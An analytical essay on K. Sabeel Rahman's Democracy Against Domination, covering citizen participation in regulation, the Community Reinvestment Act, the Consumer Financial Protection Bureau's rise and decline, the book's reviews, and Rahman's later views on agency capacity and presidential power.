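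Carty also points out that money can dominate democratic procedures. Early reformers introduced ballot measures in California to weaken political bosses, but these measures often turn into contests between wealthy interests that can pay for signatures and advertising. Arizona elects its utility commissioners, and rival energy companies have spent heavily on those elections through groups that hide their donors.

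Both of Carty's examples are mass votes, in which advertising matters a great deal. A company cannot aim a campaign at jurors before their names are drawn, and people who hear from both sides for several days are harder to win over with a slogan. But the officials who choose the speakers and write the briefings could steer a jury, so interest groups would have good reason to lobby them. Participatory budgeting relies on elections and is closer to what worries Carty, although a district's repair budget is unlikely to attract much outside money.

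### Evidence that participation changes decisions

Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and accept written comments on it from the public. In the dissertation, Rahman cites research showing that businesses take part more than other groups, and that groups able to submit sophisticated comments tend to have more influence. A paper from the Federation of American Scientists likewise concludes that current methods of public engagement tend to reinforce differences in power. Letting anyone comment is therefore not enough to give citizens equal influence, and may even widen the gap.

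Rahman's best evidence comes from the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which encouraged banks to meet the credit needs of the areas where they operated. Regulators rated each bank's record and considered the rating when the bank applied to merge or open a branch. Local groups could inspect the record, comment on it and challenge the application. Rahman's brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, *Regulation, Participation, and Policy Design*, identifies four features that gave these groups leverage:

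- The standard was flexible, so residents could help define what their area needed.
- The government published data on each bank's lending.
- Community groups could trigger a review when regulators were inattentive.
- A bad rating could cost a bank its merger.

The dissertation describes the results in two cities. In Boston in the 1990s, a coalition that included labour unions and community development corporations drew up an investment plan for the Roxbury area and prepared challenges under the act. Several large banks then agreed to negotiate, which led to an affordable mortgage plan for the region. In Pittsburgh, a multiracial coalition formed in 1988 used the published ratings to press banks for more investment in poor neighbourhoods. It also persuaded the city and the board of education to put their money in banks with better records. Only a fraction of a percent of the money from such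 agreements went to the community organisations, which suggests the organisations were not simply enriching their own members.

These cases show that citizens can change what banks do if they can threaten something the banks want. Rahman chose cities with strong organisations and did not compare them with similar cities that had none, so we cannot tell from these cases how often this happens. The wave of bank mergers at the time also gave the groups unusual leverage. Rahman wrote that by 2013 regulators were approving banks' records almost automatically, and that courts had been hostile to groups that sued.

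The act is also in tension with the first half of his programme. He favours fixed limits because they leave little room for interpretation, yet the act was useful because its standard was vague enough for residents to interpret. The two approaches can work together if Congress fixes the size of banks and communities judge how well those banks serve local borrowers. But banks can also dispute what a vague standard requires, so it suits places where citizens are organised enough to challenge them.

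The antipoverty programme of the 1960s shows that participation can lose official support when it shifts power. The Johnson administration required "maximum feasible participation" by the poor and funded local boards on which they sat with officials and business representatives. More than 1,600 boards existed by 1968. Some helped poor residents organise against city governments, which saw the boards as a threat to their authority. By 1974 the most active programmes had lost most of their funding. Rahman's white paper concludes that participation needs both organised communities and officials who accept its purpose. The second condition is hard to meet because the officials who most need outside pressure are the least likely to welcome it.

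### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Rahman's main example of a more democratic agency is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Elizabeth Warren proposed when she was a law professor at Harvard. Several agencies had shared responsibility for consumer finance, and lenders could exploit the gaps between them. A borrower with a complaint might not have known which agency to approach. The bureau combined most of this work and gave consumer groups a single place to take their concerns.

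In *Policymaking as power-building*, Rahman contrasts the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which offers outsiders few ways to take part. In its early years the bureau hired many people from the consumer movement and held town halls and public hearings. It gathered ideas for future rules through an online platform, RegulationRoom, and its community affairs office sought out students, homeowners and minority groups. Anyone could file a complaint about a financial company, and the bureau used these complaints to decide where to enforce the law.

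But the bureau was also insulated in the way managerialists recommend, with a single director and funding from the Federal Reserve that did not require an annual vote in Congress. Consumers could speak to the staff but could not choose the director or block a rule. In *Participation and Power*, Rahman distinguishes between giving people input and giving them a share of the decision, and by that test the bureau mostly offered input.

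The bureau's openness therefore depended on whoever ran it. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will. Under the Biden administration the bureau tried to cap most credit card late fees at $8, a fixed limit of the kind Rahman favours, but banks' opposition helped defeat it in court, as Law360's *CFPB Eyes Credit-Card Late Fees For Possible Rulemaking* reports. After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff, and Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half.

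The bureau still received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million the year before, according to Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*. The bureau blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers for misusing the complaint system and announced changes to it. If the bureau was right, commercial interests were exploiting a channel meant for ordinary consumers, much as Carty would expect.

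The bureau also decided to stop publishing consumers' accounts of their problems. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reported that consumer advocates warned this would make patterns of misconduct harder to see. Public information had been one source of leverage under the Community Reinvestment Act, and in this case a single agency could withdraw such information.

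Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director, testified to a House committee in July 2026, three weeks before his term was due to end (Williams, 2026, *CFPB's Vought testifies for the first time before leaving*). A federal audit later found that staff losses had made it harder for the bureau to protect its computer systems (Law360, *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures*). On December 1, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report whose subtitle describes the shifts in the bureau's priorities and workforce as "significant".

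Rahman wrote in Brooklyn Law Notes in 2017 that the financial industry's hostility to the bureau was unsurprising because of the bureau's work with consumers. But banks would also fight an ordinary expert agency that tried to cap their fees, so their opposition is little evidence of the town halls' value. The bureau's decline is a more serious problem for his theory. He had argued that expert rule is fragile because citizens have no stake in it, but his best example of a more open agency proved fragile too. He could reply that consumers never had enough power there to test the idea, since someone who files a complaint with the bureau cannot make it act, whereas a community group in Boston could put a bank's merger at risk.

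## How the book was received and how Rahman's views have developed since

The first reviewers warmly recommended the book. Most already shared some of Rahman's politics, and two had connections with him, so their praise is weaker evidence than their reservations.

### The reviews

In 2016, Kwak, who spoke at the book's launch, called Rahman's idea a possible way forward for people who think both the economy and the political system are tilted against ordinary Americans. He added that the theory still needed a fair amount of practice to support it. Kwak was already looking for a third option because he counted himself among the progressives who trust neither markets nor regulators who may later work for banks.

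In a 2017 review in Washington Monthly, Carty called the book timely and valuable but found its contrast between two kinds of regulation too stark. He connected the book to the 2016 Democratic primaries, in which Bernie Sanders promised to break up the biggest banks and Hillary Clinton promised to appoint regulators tough enough to break up any bank that failed the tests in Dodd-Frank. Carty thought Rahman had supplied the political philosophy behind Sanders's position, and he recommended it to Democrats working out what to stand for after their defeat. Carty worked at New America, a Washington think tank where Rahman was a fellow, and the magazine disclosed both affiliations.

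Dixon's views were further from Rahman's than the other reviewers' were. In her 2018 review for Jotwell, she called herself a "Chicago egalitarian", after the law school where she first taught, and said she had more sympathy than Rahman for markets and expert management. Despite her doubts about emergencies and the limits of domination, she judged the book an "important intellectual leap" that helps to connect economic theory with democratic theory.

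Kroncke, also writing for Jotwell in 2018, described the book as a leading example of scholarship on law and political economy. He warned that even sympathetic readers might balk at how closely the history is tied to Rahman's political aims. This did not trouble him, because Rahman is open about those aims and the history does not depend on them. That seems too generous, because the New Deal laws that Carty raised, which protected small shops from chains, fit badly with Rahman's story, and a historian with less at stake might have given them more space.

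A hostile review was unlikely to appear in Jotwell, whose full title is "The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)". A bookseller's page for Rahman's book also quotes CHOICE, a review journal for academic libraries, which rated the book "Highly recommended". CHOICE summarised the argument as a preference for grassroots participants over elite technocrats, which is blunter than Rahman's position because he keeps a place for experts.

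### Criticising experts in the Trump years

Rahman wrote the book out of disappointment with Barack Obama. According to Kwak, it opens with Obama's speech after winning the Iowa caucus in January 2008, in which he promised that "ordinary people can do extraordinary things". By the time most reviews appeared, Donald Trump was president and many liberals were defending scientists and civil servants against him. Kroncke noted that some Democrats had grown nostalgic for the Obama years and might now see Rahman's criticism as an indulgence.

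Kroncke answered that managerialism had helped cause the problem, because citizens who have no role in regulation are likely to feel alienated from it, and alienated citizens are easier to turn against government altogether. This is plausible, but people had other reasons for distrust after 2008, including lost homes and jobs. It is hard to know how much of their anger a more open regulatory process would have prevented.

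He also considered whether most citizens are happy to leave regulation to others. He cited the public furor over net neutrality as evidence that they are not, and thought it showed that many people want to participate but have too few ways to make it count. The example is less reassuring than he supposed, because in 2021 the New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal were fake, and that an industry-funded campaign had generated about 8.5 million of them. Millions of people did write, but the agency could not easily tell their comments from the fake ones.

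The one weakness Kroncke named outright was that the book only touches on other countries, briefly mentioning participatory regulation in Brazil, India and Indonesia. Kroncke also pointed to authoritarian governments that use technical expertise as a substitute for public participation. He called the omission an invitation to further work more than a true criticism, but it leaves out some of the best potential evidence for Rahman's argument. Participatory budgeting began in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre in 1989, and researchers have since compared Brazilian cities that adopted it with cities that did not, a comparison Rahman could not make for Boston and Pittsburgh.

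Trump's victory also made Rahman's vocabulary awkward, because commentators were now calling Trump a populist. Carty had used the same word for Rahman's position, after the Populists of the 1890s. In 2017 Rahman responded by distinguishing two kinds of populism. Exclusionary populism claims to speak for the people but treats some of them, such as immigrants or racial minorities, as outsiders. Inclusive populism opposes concentrated economic and political power on behalf of everyone subject to it.

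Rahman returned to the subject in *In conversation with Sabeel Rahman*, an interview with Equitable Growth, a think tank that studies inequality. He agrees with populists that a few people hold most of the wealth and power. But he calls right-wing populism a "convenient cloak" for policies that concentrate both further, and he doubts that its leaders are populists at all. This distinction is useful for judging a modern politician's programme, but it works less well for the movements Rahman admires because many Progressive Era reformers fit both descriptions.

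### From banks to internet platforms

Rahman's work on public utilities soon reached beyond finance. In *The New Utilities* he argued that internet platforms such as Amazon and Google had become a kind of infrastructure, because many people and businesses cannot easily do without them. A merchant who finds most of her customers through Amazon depends on it much as a farmer once depended on the only railroad in the county. Rahman proposed separating essential services from a firm's other business, requiring fair and equal treatment of users, and creating public alternatives. A separation rule might bar a company that runs an online marketplace from selling its own goods there. Such a rule would leave officials few decisions to make, but to enforce equal treatment in search results they would have to inspect a ranking system that the company changes constantly. They would then depend on the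 firm's own information, a problem Rahman had warned about in banking. In a 2025 essay, *Anti-Domination and the Future of Progressive Administration*, he treats control over data as a central form of power that regulation must reach.

### Government service

Rahman became president of Demos, a think tank that works on racial justice, in 2018. In 2021 he joined the Biden administration's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which he ran from 2022 to 2023. This White House office reviews major federal regulations before agencies can issue them, and since the Reagan administration it has judged them largely by their costs and benefits. Before running it, Rahman had criticised liberals for defending regulation in those terms.

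In the Equitable Growth interview, Rahman describes trying to change it from within by getting analysts to consider who gains and who loses from a rule, taking account of monopoly power, and finding new ways for the public to take part. The office issued new guidance on regulatory analysis in 2023, but Trump ordered its withdrawal within two weeks of returning to office in January 2025. The guidance was a technical document that few citizens had heard of, whereas Rahman had wanted reforms that would give citizens a stake in regulation.

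Rahman says the job taught him that policy is much harder to carry out than it looks to a scholar or campaigner. He also came to think that much of what people value in government depends on officials working with too few staff and outdated laws. The book is mostly about who controls an agency's decisions, while in his later work he writes much more about whether the agency can carry them out.

### Procedure and capacity

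That question had become a public argument among American liberals. Supporters of the "abundance" agenda, including the journalist Ezra Klein, argue that governments have become too slow at building housing and infrastructure. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, partly blames a "procedure fetish", the habit of adding legal steps to every decision in the belief that they make it more legitimate. Bagley has since extended the argument in a book about America's overly legalistic culture, according to University of Michigan Law School's *5Qs*.

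Rahman agrees with part of this. He told Equitable Growth that conservatives who distrusted government and liberals who feared corporate capture had both piled requirements onto agencies, and that this often just caused delay. Capture is one of the main concerns of his book, and his concession means that some earlier attempts to prevent capture left agencies less able to act against powerful companies.

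But he thinks excess procedure is a "relatively small part" of the problem. The larger part, in his view, is that agencies lack capacity, because Congress has for decades denied them the money, staff and technology they need to confront large firms. In *The Next Progressive State*, an essay from the fall of 2025, Rahman goes further and attributes much of the weakness of the American safety net to intentional sabotage by political opponents.

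His main example is the Labor Department's 2021 rule on vaccination and testing in larger workplaces, which would have covered 84 million workers. Even with a fast-track procedure, the rule took several months, partly because of review inside the executive branch. The Supreme Court then blocked it. Rahman treats the Court as the bigger obstacle, and he is right that faster drafting alone would not have saved the rule. A larger budget would not have saved it either, so the case is better evidence of judicial hostility than of a shortage of capacity.

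Disability benefits suit his argument better. Applicants can wait months or even years, which Rahman blames on thin staffing, old computer systems, and demands that applicants get documents from doctors and former employers. More money would clearly help with the first two. The paperwork is a kind of procedure, but it burdens applicants, while Bagley complains mostly about procedures that burden the agency. Rahman traces much of the paperwork to decades of political attacks on welfare recipients.

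Bagley could accept that history and still reply that procedural requirements make the sabotage possible, because opponents who want to stop a rule need a requirement they can accuse the agency of breaking. Rahman thinks the causation runs mostly the other way. Agencies add steps to protect themselves because they expect attacks from hostile judges and legislators, and cutting those steps would leave the attackers as strong as before. Both things probably happen. The disagreement matters when deciding what to do first, because Congress can repeal a procedural requirement far more quickly than anyone can change the balance of political power.

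Rahman's proposals for citizen participation make the problem harder, since a citizen jury or a proxy advocate adds a step before an agency can act. He recognises this, and warns in the same essay that progressives in a hurry to build a more effective government might bypass the public. His answer is to use participation where it improves the agency's work. People who depend on a benefit can help redesign its application process, and workers can report dangers that an inspector would miss. These examples are convincing because the participants know something the agency needs, but they give less support to a jury deliberating on bank capital.

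### Power centred on one president

Since Trump's return, Rahman has applied the idea of domination more directly to the state. *Anti-Domination and Administration* (Rahman 2025) argues that administrative agencies are central to counteracting the unaccountable power of officials and private actors, but can also be used to enforce subordination. Rahman calls the Trump administration's approach "reactionary administration". It dismantles the agencies that protect workers and consumers and strengthens those that coerce, above all in immigration enforcement. The 2025 essay adds a third element, the transfer of decisions from agencies to the president personally.

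The same essay extends the neo-republican argument about the kindly master to politics. Rahman says that if companies and individuals stop criticising the president because they fear retaliation, they have already lost their political freedom, even if the president never punishes anyone.

Supporters of presidential control argue that it is democratic because voters elect the president but not agency officials. Rahman replies in the Equitable Growth interview that an election does not make one person the embodiment of the popular will. A democratic government must also respond to the public between elections, follow a fair process and give reasons for what it does. In *The Next Progressive State*, Rahman, who had led one of the offices through which presidents control agencies, notes that presidents of both parties have expanded that control and suggests that White House staff may need less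 power over agencies.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court moved the law sharply in the other direction. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it upheld by six votes to three Trump's March 2025 dismissal of Rebecca Kelly Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer law. Since 1914 Congress had allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". The administration alleged none of these and told Slaughter only that her service was inconsistent with its priorities, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court also overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. The Court made an exception for governors of the Federal Reserve, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge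 of regulatory agencies—except for Federal Reserve* (2026).

By the standard of *Democracy Against Domination*, the ruling replaces one kind of unaccountable power with another that is more concentrated. Rahman had criticised agencies for being too far from voters, and the Court put many of them under an elected official, but the ruling gives citizens no new way to challenge what an agency does. A company facing an antitrust case now has more reason to seek the president's favour, while a consumer harmed by that company still has only one vote every four years.

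Still, the case shows that the book underrated a benefit of insulating agencies. Insulation distanced agencies from the public, but it also gave their members some protection from a president who wanted to reward allies or punish critics. Landis had a better argument for it than Rahman allowed. The exception for the Federal Reserve is also awkward for Rahman, because it preserves the independence of the institution whose growing power after 2008 he had criticised most.

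### Revision or extension

Rahman's recent work extends the book's theory and revises its programme. He still distinguishes dyadic from structural domination and still wants structural limits on private power, but he does not defend the agencies as they were. The publisher's description of his *Remaking the State* (November 2026) condemns the old administrative state as a "technocratic, expert-driven black box". Rahman and Sam Berger, both former Biden officials, likewise reject a simple return to the pre-2025 arrangements in *Building Governing Machinery for the Next Pro-Democracy Moment* (2026). Their essay accompanies a series of proposals for rebuilding federal institutions that they edit for the website Just Security (2026).

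His view of insulation has changed more. The book treated it mainly as the managerialists' mistake, but in the Equitable Growth interview he calls for independent civil servants and asks which designs might "insulate enough" from lobbying without making government remote again. He now treats insulation as something a democracy needs in the right amount, though he does not say how much that is.

He has also moved closer to two positions he once argued against. One is Carty's more generous view of the New Deal. In *A New Way of Thinking*, an excerpt from the 2026 book, Rahman credits the New Deal with a "more democratic and egalitarian" vision of society, and in his 2025 essay he praises its public electrification programme for combining limits on corporate power with democratic control. The other is Shapiro's emphasis on elections and legislatures. *The Next Progressive State* calls for a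 more proportional and responsive Congress and for closer congressional control over some spending, whereas *Democracy Against Domination* looked mainly to participation inside agencies.

Rahman now treats participation as one of four aims, alongside protecting people from harm, providing for basic needs and restraining the state's coercive powers. NOTUS's *Ex-Biden Officials Are Planning How to Build Back the Government Post-DOGE* reports his view that delivering benefits matters as much as preventing abuses of power, because "democracy can fail in many ways". To make reforms last, he suggests in the 2025 essay giving affected communities fixed points of leverage inside agencies. He cites Social Security, which has survived since 1935, as one model of durability. The other is the Voting Rights Act's requirement that certain states get federal approval before changing their election rules,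 though the Supreme Court made it unenforceable in 2013. Rahman accepts in the same essay that no agency design will stop a slide into autocracy once the constitutional checks on a president have failed.
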